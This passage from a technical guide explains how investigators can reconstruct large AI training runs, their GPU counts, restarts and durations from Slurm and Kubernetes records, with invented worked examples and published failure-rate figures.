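Event records also leave out transitory states such as DRAINING, in which a node finishes its current work before leaving service. Clusters like Meta's keep mildly faulty nodes in service until their jobs end. On these clusters, the recorded event may begin only after the job ends, even if a health check found the fault hours earlier.

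For rented cloud nodes, the Slurm database can also store the provider's instance ID and machine type next to the Slurm node name, with start and end times. The command `sacctmgr show instance` prints these rows. Where they exist, they can connect a tenant's node names to the provider's billing records.

### One attempt, field by field

The table shows how the first attempt of the invented job 5001 might appear on a cluster running Slurm 26.05 with GPU accounting switched on.

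| Field | Value | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 5001 | The second attempt has the same number |
| SLUID | s9FQ2KT7M4XD00 | Identifies this attempt only |
| OriginalSLUID | s9FQ2KT7M4XD00 | Matches the SLUID, so this is not a later part of a resized job |
| User, Account | mlee, foundation | The login name and the project |
| JobName | pretrain-a | The user's choice, and weak evidence by itself |
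| SubmitLine | sbatch --nodes=128 --gpus-per-node=8 --time=7-00:00:00 train.sh | A request for 1,024 GPUs for up to seven days |
| WorkDir | /shared/pretrain-a | A place to look for logs and settings |
| Submit | 2026-09-01T09:00:00 | The original submission time |
| Eligible | 2026-09-01T09:00:00 | Nothing prevented the job from being considered at once |
| Start | 2026-09-01T15:00:00 | The job waited six hours for nodes |
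| End | 2026-09-04T02:50:00 | The attempt lasted 59 hours and 50 minutes |
| NNodes | 128 | The number allocated, because the job did start |
| AllocTRES | cpu=24576,gres/gpu=1024,node=128 | Slurm assigned all 1,024 GPUs |
| NodeList | gpu[001-128] | The names to look up in the node events |
| State | NODE_FAIL | Slurm ended the attempt because a node failed |
| ExitCode | 1:0 | An older version might show 0:0 |
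| FailedNode | gpu057 | Should match a node event at about 02:50 |
| Restarts | 0 | No earlier restart under this job ID |

The row for the second attempt would have the same job ID, name, submit line and directory. Its SLUID and OriginalSLUID would be new, its submission time would be 02:55 on 4 September, and its restart count would be 1. If the operator had left out --duplicates, the export would contain only that second row.

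## Reading Kubernetes records

Kubernetes has no counterpart to Slurm's accounting database. It stores objects, such as pods and nodes, and each object has a specification (what the user asked for) and a status (its current condition). Kubernetes overwrites the status whenever it changes, and deleting the object removes both. Slurm would still have a row for job 5001 a year after the job ended, unless an administrator had purged it, but a Kubernetes object for the same work might be gone the next day. An investigator would then depend on whatever the operator had copied elsewhere.

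The objects are in a database, etcd, and every program that reads or changes them goes through the API server. By default, the server has etcd delete old versions of objects every five minutes, according to the Kubernetes reference page *kube-apiserver*. A backup of etcd therefore shows the cluster at one moment and very little of what came before. If the operator took nightly backups, they can at least show which jobs existed each night.

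A single Kubernetes cluster can be large enough for a frontier training run. The 60,000-GPU run in the estimate by Heim and colleagues would need 7,500 nodes with eight GPUs each. Amazon announced in July 2025 that its managed Kubernetes service supports up to 100,000 nodes in a cluster, enough for 800,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Google described a 130,000-node test cluster that November. These clusters are among the largest that providers have documented. They show how many nodes the software can manage, but not that anyone has trained a model at that size.

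### How long the records last

Events are short notes that Kubernetes attaches to objects, for example to record that the scheduler could not find a node for a pod. The API server keeps them for one hour by default. According to AWS's *Managing Kubernetes control plane events in Amazon EKS*, customers of Amazon's managed service cannot change this limit because too many events could slow the cluster down. AWS describes a program that copies events to its CloudWatch logging service, but the customer has to install it. An investigator who asks for the events of a run that ended last week will get them only if somebody had already set up an export.

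Jobs last longer. In Kubernetes, a Job with a capital J is an object that creates pods and replaces those that fail until enough have succeeded. A finished Job normally stays until someone deletes it, but users can set a field, ttlSecondsAfterFinished, to have Kubernetes delete it a fixed time after it ends. Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* explains that administrators can apply such a limit to every Job automatically. A Job that disappeared after an hour may therefore have been deleted under an ordinary cluster policy, not because someone wanted to hide it.

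Deleting a Job also deletes its pods, according to Kubernetes' *Jobs*. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* confirms that this is the default, but a user can choose to keep the pods. Suspending a Job deletes its active pods but not the Job itself.

Finished pods can disappear while their Job is still running. Kubernetes once had to keep them until the whole Job completed, because it counted them to track progress. Kubernetes' *KEP-2307* set out a way of counting that does not need them. Kubernetes also starts to delete finished pods when their number across the whole cluster passes a limit, which is 12,500 by default according to Tenable's security guideline *1.3.1 Ensure that the --terminated-pod-gc-threshold argument is set as appropriate*. If a 7,500-node run used one pod per node, two restarts that replaced every pod would leave 15,000 finished pods and exceed the limit.

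### What an audit log holds

Kubernetes' audit log, a record of requests to the API server, is the closest thing it has to a job history. Users, the scheduler and the nodes all send their requests to that server, so a complete log can cover a job from submission to deletion. But Kubernetes' *Auditing* states that the server records no audit events unless the operator supplies a policy file.

The policy is a list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request determines how much the log keeps:

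- None keeps nothing.
- Metadata keeps the user, the time, the action and the object's name.
- Request also keeps the body of the request, such as the full specification of a new pod.
- RequestResponse also keeps the server's reply.

Under a Metadata rule, the entry for a new Job might look like this, with some fields left out:

```
{"level": "Metadata", "verb": "create",
 "user": {"username": "mlee"},
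 "objectRef": {"apiGroup": "batch", "resource": "jobs",
               "namespace": "research", "name": "pretrain-b"},
 "responseStatus": {"code": 201},
 "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-10-01T10:00:00.000000Z"}
```

The code 201 means the server created the object. Refused requests also leave entries, so a reader who counts entries without checking the code may count jobs that never existed. This entry gives the Job's name and who submitted it, but not how many pods it asked for.

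Many operators probably start from the sample audit policy in the Kubernetes documentation, which omits some details an investigator needs. It keeps full request and response bodies for pods, so the log includes each pod's GPU request, program and command. But it keeps only metadata for pod status updates, which nodes use to report exit codes and restarts. The log can therefore show that a node reported something about a pod at 18:10, but not what it reported. Jobs fall under the final catch-all rule, which also keeps only metadata, so an investigator has to work out a Job's size by counting its pods.

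The user in a log entry may be a program. A person creates the Job, but a part of Kubernetes called the Job controller creates the pods, so the log lists the controller's account as their creator. To identify the person, the investigator has to follow each pod's owner reference back to the Job and find the request that created it. A request that modifies an object may contain only the changed fields, such as a new number of pods for a Job that grows or shrinks, so it can be hard to interpret on its own.

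Operators can limit audit log files by age, number and size. Datadog's *Logs for API server audits should be retained for 30 days*, which describes a widely used security benchmark, recommends keeping them for at least 30 days or as the business requires. If logs are kept for only 30 days, the record of a six-week training run's submission could be deleted before the run ends. On a busy cluster, the limits on file size and number may remove entries before they reach the age limit.

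The API server can also lose entries before they are stored. If the operator sends the log to a remote service, the server by default buffers up to 10,000 entries and drops any that do not fit. Starting thousands of pods at once produces a burst of requests, so the start of a very large job is a likely place for a gap. The server counts entries lost to export errors in apiserver_audit_error_total, and the investigator should request that count with the log. An optional setting also shortens entries above a size limit, 100 kilobytes by default, by first removing the request and response bodies.

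### Gang scheduling in Kueue and Volcano

The standard Kubernetes scheduler only recently gained gang scheduling, so older records usually show a common add-on instead, such as Kueue or Volcano. Kueue's Workload and Volcano's PodGroup are different from the native Kubernetes objects with the same names. Readers can tell them apart by the API group in the record, which is kueue.x-k8s.io for Kueue, scheduling.volcano.sh for Volcano and scheduling.k8s.io for the native objects.

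Kueue controls when a job may start and normally leaves the choice of nodes to the scheduler. It keeps a Job suspended until the quota has room for it. The Kueue Workload lists conditions with times, including QuotaReserved, Admitted and Finished. Admitted shows that the Job had permission to use the requested resources, but its pods may still have waited because nodes were faulty or the free GPUs were in the wrong places. Operators can set Kueue to evict a Job whose pods are not all ready within a time limit. With that setting on, the Workload also has a PodsReady condition, which is better evidence that the whole job started.

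Volcano is itself a scheduler. The minMember field in its PodGroup gives the number of pods that must be able to start together, and the phase shows whether the group is waiting or running. Kubernetes overwrites the phase as the job progresses, so a PodGroup exported after the job has ended doesn't show how long the job waited.

The add-ons Kueue and Volcano will remain in use, because the Kubernetes design proposal for native gang scheduling leaves multiple queues and fair sharing between users to them. One training job may therefore have a Kueue Workload, a native Workload, a PodGroup and a Job, all describing the same 512 pods. To avoid counting the same accelerators several times, the investigator should count them from the pods and use the other objects to group the pods.

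### The native Workload and PodGroup

The native interface changed in each of its first three versions, so an investigator needs the cluster's version to know which fields to expect.

| Version | Where the group is defined | Field that links a pod to its group | API version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | Inside a Workload | workloadRef | v1alpha1 |
| 1.36 | In a PodGroup made from a Workload template | schedulingGroup | v1alpha2 |
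| 1.37 | In a PodGroup made from a Workload template | schedulingGroup | v1beta1 |

In all three, the minCount field is the minimum number of pods that must start together. A Job with 512 pods and a minCount of 480 can start with 480 pods and add the rest later, so the group's real size may be larger than minCount. According to the Kubernetes 1.35 announcement, the time limit for finding room for the pods is five minutes.

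Kubernetes 1.36 separated the PodGroup from the Workload, so each group now has its own status. *KEP-5832* (2026) explains that a Workload holding the status of many groups could reach the database's limit of 1.5 megabytes per object. The announcement of version 1.36 shows a PodGroup whose PodGroupScheduled condition has the value True and a time.

The current design calls this condition PodGroupInitiallyScheduled, which is a more accurate name. Once it becomes True it never changes back, even if nodes fail and the group falls below its minimum. Its recorded time also stays the same, so it helps date the start of a job. A value of True on the last day of a run shows only that the scheduler once found room for the group, not how many pods were still running.

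Even the beta interface in version 1.37, released in 2026, is off by default, according to the Kubernetes announcement, so a cluster without PodGroups may still have run many large training jobs. The same version made minCount editable, but a new value applies only when the scheduler next places pods. The minCount in an exported PodGroup may therefore differ from the one in force when the job started.

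A PodGroup does not always mean gang scheduling, either. Kubernetes 1.36 automatically chose gang scheduling for Jobs with a fixed number of numbered pods that all run at once, if the operator had enabled the link between Jobs and PodGroups. In 1.37 the user has to request it. Otherwise the Job gets a PodGroup with the "basic" policy, and the scheduler places its pods one at a time. Under that policy the condition can become True when only one pod has a node. The investigator should therefore check the schedulingPolicy field. Even gang scheduling does not prove that a Job was training, because operators also use it for inference.

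A large job may have several PodGroups. Kubernetes 1.37 added the experimental CompositePodGroup object, which can require several groups, such as a group of workers and the program that directs them, to start together. Each member group has the field parentCompositePodGroupName, which the investigator can use to find all the groups in one job and add up their pods.

### Where restarts appear

Kubernetes can restart part of a job without replacing anything, or replace every pod. The place to look depends on which of these happened.

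| What restarted | What keeps its identity | Where the evidence is | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A container inside its pod | The pod | restartCount in the pod's status | With the pod |
| One pod, replaced by its Job | The Job | A new pod, and the count of failed pods in the Job's status | The old pod may go first; the count goes with the Job |
| Every Job in a JobSet | The JobSet | restarts in the JobSet's status | With the JobSet |
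| A Job that Kueue evicted | The Job and the Kueue Workload | The Evicted and Requeued conditions | Later changes overwrite them; the rest goes with the Workload |
| A Volcano job | The Volcano job | retryCount in its status | With the Volcano job |

JobSet is an add-on that manages several Jobs as one unit. By default, the whole JobSet fails if one of its Jobs fails. If the user has set a failure policy with maxRestarts above zero, JobSet instead deletes all the Jobs and creates new ones with the same names. Volcano also reuses pod names, so names don't reliably show what restarted. Every object has a unique identifier (UID), which Kubernetes does not reuse. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* explains that a pod never moves to another node and that a replacement has a new UID even if it has the same name. If two records show the same pod name with different UIDs, Kubernetes replaced the pod between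 them.

A container restart leaves less of a record. The pod keeps its UID and stays on the same node, and its restart count goes up by one. The pod's status covers only the container's current run and the one before, with an exit code and start and finish times for a run that has ended. A pod with a restart count of seven has lost the details of most of its earlier runs. Kubernetes waits longer to restart the container after each repeated crash, from 10 seconds up to five minutes, so a short gap before a restart does not mean the job was waiting for nodes.

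Kubernetes 1.36 also enabled by default a feature that lets users restart all the containers in a pod together. The pod's PodRestartInPlace condition is True while the containers stop, then changes to False before they start again. Someone who exports the pod afterwards can see that such a restart happened, but not every time it happened.

Conditions have the same limitation in Kueue. A Workload's list of conditions has one entry for each type, so a Job that Kueue evicted five times still has a single Evicted entry. The Workload's requeue count may not help, because it covers evictions for taking too long to get ready and leaves out those that made room for a Job with higher priority. Recent versions of Kueue keep a separate count of evictions by reason, but that count is also lost when the Workload is deleted.

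### Recovering a 512-pod job

Suppose the user mlee ran a Job called pretrain-b on a Kubernetes 1.37 cluster. The Job had 512 numbered pods, one per node, with eight GPUs each. Failed containers could restart inside their pods, and mlee had set a high limit on retries. Kubernetes deleted the Job and its pods a day after it ended, and the investigator arrives a month later.

The operator had used the sample audit policy and kept the log for 90 days. It had also installed kube-state-metrics, an add-on that publishes the state of Kubernetes objects as numbers, and stored a reading every 30 seconds in Prometheus, a metrics database. Prometheus deletes readings after 15 days by default, but the operator had raised the limit to 90.

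| Time | Audit log | Stored metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October, 10:00 | mlee creates the Job; the Job controller creates 512 pods | 512 pods waiting |
| 1 October, 14:20 | The scheduler assigns the pods to 512 nodes | 512 pods running within a minute |
| 5 October, 02:50 | Nodes update the status of 511 pods; at 02:56 Kubernetes deletes one pod and creates another | One node stops responding; the restart counts of the other 511 pods rise from 0 to 1 |
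| 9 October, 18:10 | Nodes update the status of 512 pods | The restart counts of all 512 pods rise by 1 |
| 15 October, 07:30 | Nodes update the status of 512 pods | 512 pods succeeded |
| 16 October, 07:30 | Kubernetes deletes the Job | The Job's readings stop |

The audit log has 513 pod creations, one more than the Job's size. Each pod's specification includes its number within the Job, and two pods have the number 56, so the second replaced the first. That leaves 512 places with eight GPUs each, or 4,096 GPUs.

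The pods entered the queue at 10:00, but the run started at 14:20, when the scheduler assigned them to nodes. From 14:20 until 07:30 on 15 October is about 329 hours, or at most 1.35 million accelerator-hours. The investigator can recover the node names because the sample policy keeps the body of each assignment.

On 5 October, Kubernetes replaced one pod and the other 511 containers restarted, as expected when a synchronous program loses one of its members. The metrics show the restarts, but the audit log alone would suggest a minor repair because it shows only the replacement. The replacement came six minutes after the failure because Kubernetes by default waits five minutes before removing pods from a node it cannot reach.

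The restart on 9 October created no new pods. The log contains a burst of status updates without their contents, which suggests a restart but could have other causes. The evidence for the restart comes from the metrics, where all 512 restart counts rose between one reading and the next. The time the Job ended also comes from the metrics, because the updates in the log do not show whether the pods succeeded or failed.

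Some facts about the run cannot be recovered from these records:

- The cause of the second restart. The exit codes were in the status updates, whose contents the log did not keep, and the events expired within an hour. The operator could have stored exit codes as a metric but had not.
- The minCount, and whether mlee asked for gang scheduling at all. The log has only metadata for the Job and its PodGroup. The scheduler placed all 512 pods within a minute, but it might have done the same without gang scheduling if enough nodes had become free together.
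- The work lost in each restart. That depends on the checkpoints, which Kubernetes does not track.

If the operator had kept Prometheus's default retention period of 15 days, all the readings from the run would have been deleted by the time the investigator arrived. The audit log would still have recorded the Job's size and start time, but it would have shown only one replaced pod, even though the whole program had restarted twice.

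## Joining separate job records into one training run

A scheduler's export lists jobs and attempts, but an investigator usually wants to know about a training run. The right unit is the "job run" that Kokolis and colleagues use for their measurements, but Slurm has no field for it, so the investigator has to work out which records belong together. An investigator who joins too few records will mistake a large run for a series of small jobs. Joining too many has the opposite effect, and a series of experiments will look like one large run.

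### The procedure

The steps use Slurm's field names.

1. **Collect every attempt under each job ID.** This requires an export with `--duplicates`. Not every repeated ID is a new attempt. SchedMD lists three other causes: a change in the job's size, reuse of an old number, and federation, in which several clusters hold copies of a job until one of them starts it. The copies that did not start have the state REVOKED and should be dropped. Rows left by a change of size belong to the same attempt.
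2. **Link jobs that have different IDs.** Starting from one large job, look for others with the same account, job name, working directory and number of nodes, then check for dependencies and short gaps. Write down the reason for each link so that somebody else can challenge it.
3. **Put the attempts in order of start time.** Job IDs can give the wrong order. Suppose an engineer has already queued job 102 when a node failure stops job 101. Job 102 may start while Slurm is still holding job 101 back after the requeue, so the run continues in job 102 and then returns to job 101.
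4. **Remove overlaps.** Some are copies of the same record, for example from two exports that cover the same week. Others are jobs that really did run at the same time on different nodes. One of them may have been testing a checkpoint, or training a branch, which is a second version of the model that starts from the same checkpoint with different settings. List these jobs separately from the main sequence.
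5. **Report the span, the running time and the gaps.** The span runs from the first start to the last end. The running time is the total time during which at least one attempt in the main sequence was running, with any remaining overlap counted once. The gaps are the difference:

gaps = span − running time.

In the sixteen-day run described earlier, the three attempts lasted 59 hours 50 minutes, 168 hours and 113 hours, for a total running time of 340 hours 50 minutes. The span from the first start to the last end is 349 hours, so the gaps between attempts total 8 hours 10 minutes. The six hours that job 5001 first spent in the queue fall outside this span, so a report should give them separately.

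In Kubernetes, the investigator first uses a Job's UID to collect all its pods. If someone deleted the Job and created it again, the investigator has to link the two Jobs by name, user, program and storage location.

### Strong and weak links

The best evidence that one job continued another is that the later job loaded a checkpoint the earlier one had saved. The training program's log usually shows this, and a stored batch script sometimes does. The table ranks this evidence alongside evidence from the scheduler's records.

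| Link between two records | Strength | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The later job loaded the earlier job's checkpoint | Strong | Several branches can load the same checkpoint |
| Same job ID | Strong | Slurm eventually reuses numbers |
| A dependency that names the earlier job | Strong evidence of a planned order | The later job may test the model instead of training it |
| Same working directory and submission command | Moderate | A team may run many experiments from one directory |
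| Same job name | Weak | Engineers reuse names and change them |
| Same number of nodes | Weak for common sizes, stronger for rare ones | A run can change size between jobs |
| Short gap | Weak | On a busy cluster, another job starts whenever one ends |
| Same user or account | Weak | An account may cover a whole team's work |

Several weak links between jobs do not necessarily add up to a strong one, because they may share a source. The name, directory, node count and time limit, for example, often come from the same submission script. If an engineer copies that script and changes one setting to run a new experiment, the new job will match the old one in all four fields even though it belongs to a different training run.

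Other fields may help because they are chosen separately. SchedMD's manual lists `StdOut`, the file pattern for a job's output; `Reservation`, the name of any set of nodes reserved for the job; and `WCKey`, a free label for grouping work across accounts. Two jobs that write to the same log file are more likely to belong to the same run than two that only share an account.

Dependencies are hard to find because `sacct` has no field for them. A dependency typed on the command line appears in SubmitLine, but the investigator needs the stored batch script to find one set there. Job times can also suggest a dependency if the later job's Submit time is well before the earlier job's End time and its Eligible time is at or just after that End time. A user who releases a held job when the earlier one ends would produce the same pattern.

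Many engineers never declare dependencies between their jobs. *Applying Process Mining on Scientific Workflows* (2023) describes users who wait for one Slurm job to finish and then submit the next by hand. Slurm treats these jobs as independent, and only the user knows that they are related. So a missing dependency is not evidence that two jobs were separate.

No single cut-off defines a short gap between jobs. If a user runs 512-node jobs twice a year, two of them an hour apart probably belong to the same run. If the user's team always has several such jobs waiting, a one-minute gap shows only that the cluster was full. A long gap doesn't rule out a link either, because a run can stop for days during maintenance and continue from its checkpoint.

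### A false merge and a false split

The table shows two pairs of invented jobs, all submitted by the user mlee under the same account. The first pair is two separate runs that look like one, and the second is a single run that looks like two.

| Field | Job 6201 | Job 6202 | Job 6310 | Job 6355 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobName | pretrain-c | pretrain-c | pretrain-d | pd-lowlr |
| WorkDir | /shared/pretrain-c | /shared/pretrain-c | /shared/pretrain-d | /shared/pd-lowlr |
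| NNodes | 128 | 128 | 128 | 96 |
| Start | 1 October, 10:00 | 7 October, 22:06 | 20 October, 08:00 | 27 October, 12:00 |
| End | 7 October, 22:00 | 14 October, 09:00 | 26 October, 17:00 | 2 November, 12:00 |
| State | COMPLETED | COMPLETED | CANCELLED | COMPLETED |

Jobs 6201 and 6202 were separate training runs. In them, mlee compared two mixtures of training data, and each job trained a new model from the beginning. An investigator might report them as a single run of almost 13 days, because they match in every descriptive field and the second started six minutes after the first ended. The only difference was in a settings file that mlee edited between the jobs. Even a stored batch script would not reveal the edit if it gave only the file's name, but the training logs would show that both jobs started at step zero.

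Experiments like these are common. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes an AI cluster that a single tenant used to develop language models. From mid-January to early March 2025, the tenant was training various base models on various datasets, but the jobs of 17 to 32 nodes that it regularly submitted look like the pieces of one seven-week run.

Jobs 6310 and 6355 belong to one training run, although they have different names, directories and sizes, with a gap of 19 hours between them. Training had become unstable, so mlee cancelled the first job, lowered the learning rate (the size of each change to the model) and continued under a new name. The second job used 96 nodes because some others were in repair. Its stored script loads a checkpoint from `/shared/pretrain-d`, which is enough to join the two jobs. A program that groups jobs by name would report two runs of about six days each.

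Someone who wanted to hide a large run could deliberately split it in the same way, using several accounts as well as several job names. A search by job name would miss this. It is safer to list every job above a certain size, whatever its name or owner, and ask the tenant to explain each one.

When the links between jobs are uncertain, the investigator can report two versions of the run. The narrow version includes only jobs with strong links, and the broad version adds every job that could plausibly belong. If even the broad version is below a legal threshold, these jobs cannot amount to a reportable run. A claim that the run crossed the threshold should be based on the narrow version.

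### How time limits divide a healthy run

With a time limit of 48 hours, a 30-day run needs at least 15 jobs. If no failures occur, the records contain a series of jobs of the same size, each lasting almost exactly 48 hours and starting soon after the previous one ended. This pattern is good evidence of a single training run, because independent experiments seldom all need the same amount of time. It is weaker evidence if the user runs many separate experiments that all continue until they reach the time limit.

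The training of Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, is a documented case of one run spread over many jobs. Its developers trained the larger, 70-billion-parameter version on Alps, a public supercomputer with four GPUs per node. According to *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, the run used between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs over several months, and the operators extended the queue's time limit to 48 hours for such large jobs. The report estimates that a run like this would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs once everything worked, which means at least 45 jobs at 48 hours each.

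The developers automated the sequence. Once a job had started properly, it submitted the next one to the queue. Every job used Slurm's option `--dependency=singleton`, which allows only one job with the same name and user to run at a time. A few minutes before the time limit, Slurm sent the training program a signal, and the program saved a checkpoint and exited.

A program that exits before its time limit will probably leave the state COMPLETED, not TIMEOUT, with a running time slightly under 48 hours, so a search for TIMEOUT could miss every planned stop. The singleton option makes the job name a better link than usual, because the sequence only works if the name stays the same. But a shared name does not prove that one job continued another, because two unrelated experiments with the same name and user would also have to take turns.

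The run's node count varied from 512 to 1,024, so a rule that joined only jobs of equal size would have split it. A rule based only on the team and the machine would have joined the jobs for two different models. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that the same project finished the 70-billion-parameter model first and then trained one with 8 billion. They also describe an interruption when a storm affected the lake-water cooling system, which can leave a long gap in the middle of a run.

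Failures and shared use of the machine can break up a run much more than the time limit does. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe further training of the same models to handle images and audio. Each Slurm job opened a new segment in the training log, so the published segment counts show how finely each phase was divided:

| Phase of the 70-billion-parameter model | GPUs | Segments | Total hours | Average hours per segment |
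|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 2,048 | 21 | 158 | 7.5 |
| Stage 2 | 2,048 | 65 | 463 | 7.1 |
| Stage 3 | 2,048 | 15 | 113 | 7.5 |

For about two weeks, another project needed the whole machine, so training could continue only at night and on weekends. Xu and colleagues attribute the segments to such scheduling windows and to failures, but don't give the share of each. Slurm's records may contain more jobs than the training log has segments, because every job tested its nodes before training began, and a job that failed this test could have ended before it logged anything. Very short jobs between longer ones can therefore belong to the run.

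A shared project account is weak evidence that jobs belong to the same training run. The project received about 9 million GPU-hours in total, but the logged segments for both models come to only about 2 million, of which the 70-billion-parameter model accounts for about 1.8 million. Attributing the project's whole total to that model would overstate its use about five times, because the total includes experiments, evaluation and later stages of development.

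The investigator also has to decide where a run begins. The 2026 training started from the finished 2025 models, so it could count as a new run or as a continuation of the old one. The original 70-billion-parameter run used around 6 million GPU-hours. Unless the relevant law or contract settles the matter, a report should give the GPU-hours for the original run and the 2026 training both separately and together.

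When Slurm requeues a job, its time limit appears to restart with the new attempt, as the sixteen-day example assumed, but SchedMD's manual page for `sacct` does not state this. An investigator can confirm from the records that the limit applied to each attempt separately if the attempts under one job ID ran for longer in total than the job's Timelimit and nobody changed that limit.

### A 512-node run in 57 attempts

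Suppose an engineer trains a model on 512 nodes (4,096 GPUs) for 21 days of running time. The job's time limit is seven days, and Slurm requeues it automatically after each node failure. After 7 and 14 days of running time, the engineer cancels the job to change the training data and then resubmits it, so the run has three job IDs.

Assume five failures per thousand node-days, where a node-day is one node running for one day. The expected number of interruptions is

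512 nodes × 21 days × 5/1,000 = 53.8,

or about 54. Dividing the 504 hours of running time by 53.8 gives an average of 9.4 hours between failures. Each of the three submissions starts one attempt and each interruption starts another, so the run has 57 attempts.

If the seven-day time limit restarts after every requeue, it will almost never end an attempt in this run, because the attempt would have to go seven days without a failure. With failures at random moments, on average 9.4 hours apart, the chance of that is e^(−168/9.4), or about one in 60 million. Regular seven-day pieces therefore suggest a small or unusually reliable run. A large run on ordinary hardware is more likely to leave dozens of pieces of irregular length.

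Suppose the 54 interruptions fall evenly across the three jobs, Slurm restarts the job five minutes after each one, and the two resubmissions leave gaps totalling 3.5 hours. The last column of the table gives the expected length of each job's final attempt, which is the only attempt a default `sacct` query shows.

| Job ID | Attempts | Running time | Gaps between attempts | Final state | Visible by default |
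|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8101 | 19 | 168 hours | 1.5 hours | CANCELLED | 9.4 hours |
| 8164 | 19 | 168 hours | 1.5 hours | CANCELLED | 9.4 hours |
| 8230 | 19 | 168 hours | 1.5 hours | COMPLETED | 9.4 hours |
| Total | 57 | 504 hours | 4.5 hours | | 28 hours |

With the 3.5 hours between jobs, the gaps come to 8 hours and the span to 512 hours, or 21 days and 8 hours.

The default query returns three rows covering about 28 of the run's 504 hours. They look like three short jobs about a week apart, two of which the user cancelled, and an investigator could easily mistake them for abandoned tests. If the cluster has the Restarts field, its value is 18 in each row, so 54 attempts are missing from the output.

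Filtering a complete export by state can do the same damage. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026), a study of records from the French supercomputer Jean Zay, removed duplicate job IDs by dropping all records with the states REQUEUED and NODE_FAIL. That suits a study that needs one row per job, but here it would delete all 54 interrupted attempts.

These figures are averages. A real run with the same failure rate might have about 40 to 70 interruptions. The visible time varies more because it depends on only three attempts. It would be between 10 and 50 hours in about four cases out of five.

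A published run of similar length suggests that the assumed failure rate is reasonable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 21.9 days of training on 6,144 GPUs with 103 recoveries, about one every five hours. If each node had eight GPUs, that is about six recoveries per thousand node-days. The median time from an interruption to the next training step was 9.7 minutes, including 5.5 minutes to detect the failure, shut down and reschedule. Gaps of a few minutes are therefore plausible in a run of this size. The records would contain at least 104 attempts if every recovery had gone through Slurm as a requeue, but could show a single attempt of almost 22 days if training had restarted within the job.

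## What failures and restarts show in the records

The 57 attempts in the 512-node example came from an assumed rate of five failures per thousand node-days. Published figures from real clusters and training runs show how realistic that rate is. An investigator can use these figures to estimate how often a job of a given size should stop, and ask for an explanation if the records show far more or far fewer stops.

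### Failures on Meta's research clusters

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Kokolis and colleagues, whose data cover more than 150 million GPU-hours on Meta's two research clusters of Nvidia A100s. The larger cluster, RSC-1, had about 16,000 GPUs and ran many kinds of machine-learning work, including language-model training. RSC-2 had about 8,000 GPUs and mainly served computer-vision research.

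The table shows how jobs on RSC-1 ended.

| Final state | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| COMPLETED | 59.8% | 15.7% |
| FAILED, no hardware cause found | 23.7% | 21.1% |
| FAILED, hardware cause found | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| NODE_FAIL | 0.1% | 12.2% |
| PREEMPTED | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| CANCELLED | 4.2% | 14.2% |
| REQUEUED | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| TIMEOUT | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| OUT_OF_MEMORY | 0.1% | 0.0% |

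Hardware failures ended 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU time, because large jobs fail most often and use the most machines. An investigator who kept only COMPLETED jobs would discard 84% of the GPU time. The pattern is similar but weaker on three clusters outside Meta, where *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that completed jobs used about 20% to 50% of the resources.

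The state NODE_FAIL does not cover every hardware failure. A faulty GPU can crash the training program while the node still responds to Slurm, and the job then ends as FAILED, just as it would after a programming error. Kokolis and colleagues compared each FAILED job with the node health checks and blamed the hardware if a critical check had failed in the job's last ten minutes or in the five minutes after it ended. These jobs make up about a third of the GPU time affected by hardware failures. An investigator can make the same comparison with node events, although a match in time does not prove the cause.

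Kokolis and colleagues calculated a failure rate for all jobs on more than 128 GPUs by dividing the number of hardware failures of both kinds by the node-days those jobs had used. The rate was 6.50 failures per thousand node-days on RSC-1 and 2.34 on RSC-2.

These are averages, and the underlying rates varied a great deal over time. On RSC-1, the 30-day average moved between about 2.5 and 17.5. A driver bug raised it in late 2023, and a few nodes with bad network links raised it in the summer of 2024. New health checks also seemed to raise the rate, because they caught faults that operators had missed. A rate from the same cluster and month is therefore much better than a published average.

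The study also describes a 1,024-GPU job that ended in NODE_FAIL and went back into the queue 35 times. To make room for it, Slurm preempted other jobs a total of 548 times, on more than 7,000 GPUs. If every requeue led to a new start, a full export would contain 36 rows for this job, and the default `sacct` output would contain one.

Thirty-six attempts may amount to very little training. If most lasted a few minutes, the program was probably crashing soon after each start. If they lasted hours, it had time to save checkpoints and make progress. A burst of PREEMPTED rows from other users just before a job starts suggests that the job was large and had high priority, but the investigator will see this only in an export that covers all users.

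### How often a job of a given size should stop

Suppose that each node fails at an average rate of r failures per day, that nodes fail independently, and that any failure stops the job. A job on N nodes then fails N × r times per day, so its mean time to failure is

MTTF = 1 / (N × r).

A job on 16,384 GPUs uses 2,048 nodes. At the RSC-1 rate, it would fail 2,048 × 0.0065 = 13.3 times per day, or once every 1.8 hours, as Kokolis and colleagues also project. At the RSC-2 rate, it would fail 4.8 times per day, or once every five hours. The formula fitted their observations on RSC-1 for jobs of 32 to 4,096 GPUs, the largest of which is a quarter the size of this job.

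Kokolis and colleagues give an MTTF of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs, but the formula gives 28.8 hours for 128 nodes at the RSC-1 failure rate. They also give around ten hours for jobs of about 4,000 GPUs, and a smaller job should not fail more often than a larger one. The 7.9-hour figure is probably a mistake, although it remains in the study's revised version of February 2025. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper about keeping training going through interruptions, repeats it. An investigator who relied on it would expect more than three times as many failures as the formula predicts.

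The formula can also give a rough estimate of the number of nodes from how often failures occur. If hardware failures stopped a job every three hours, the range of failure rates on RSC-1 would be consistent with anything from about 460 to 3,200 nodes. AllocTRES records the number of nodes directly, so the estimate is more useful for checking that figure than for replacing it.

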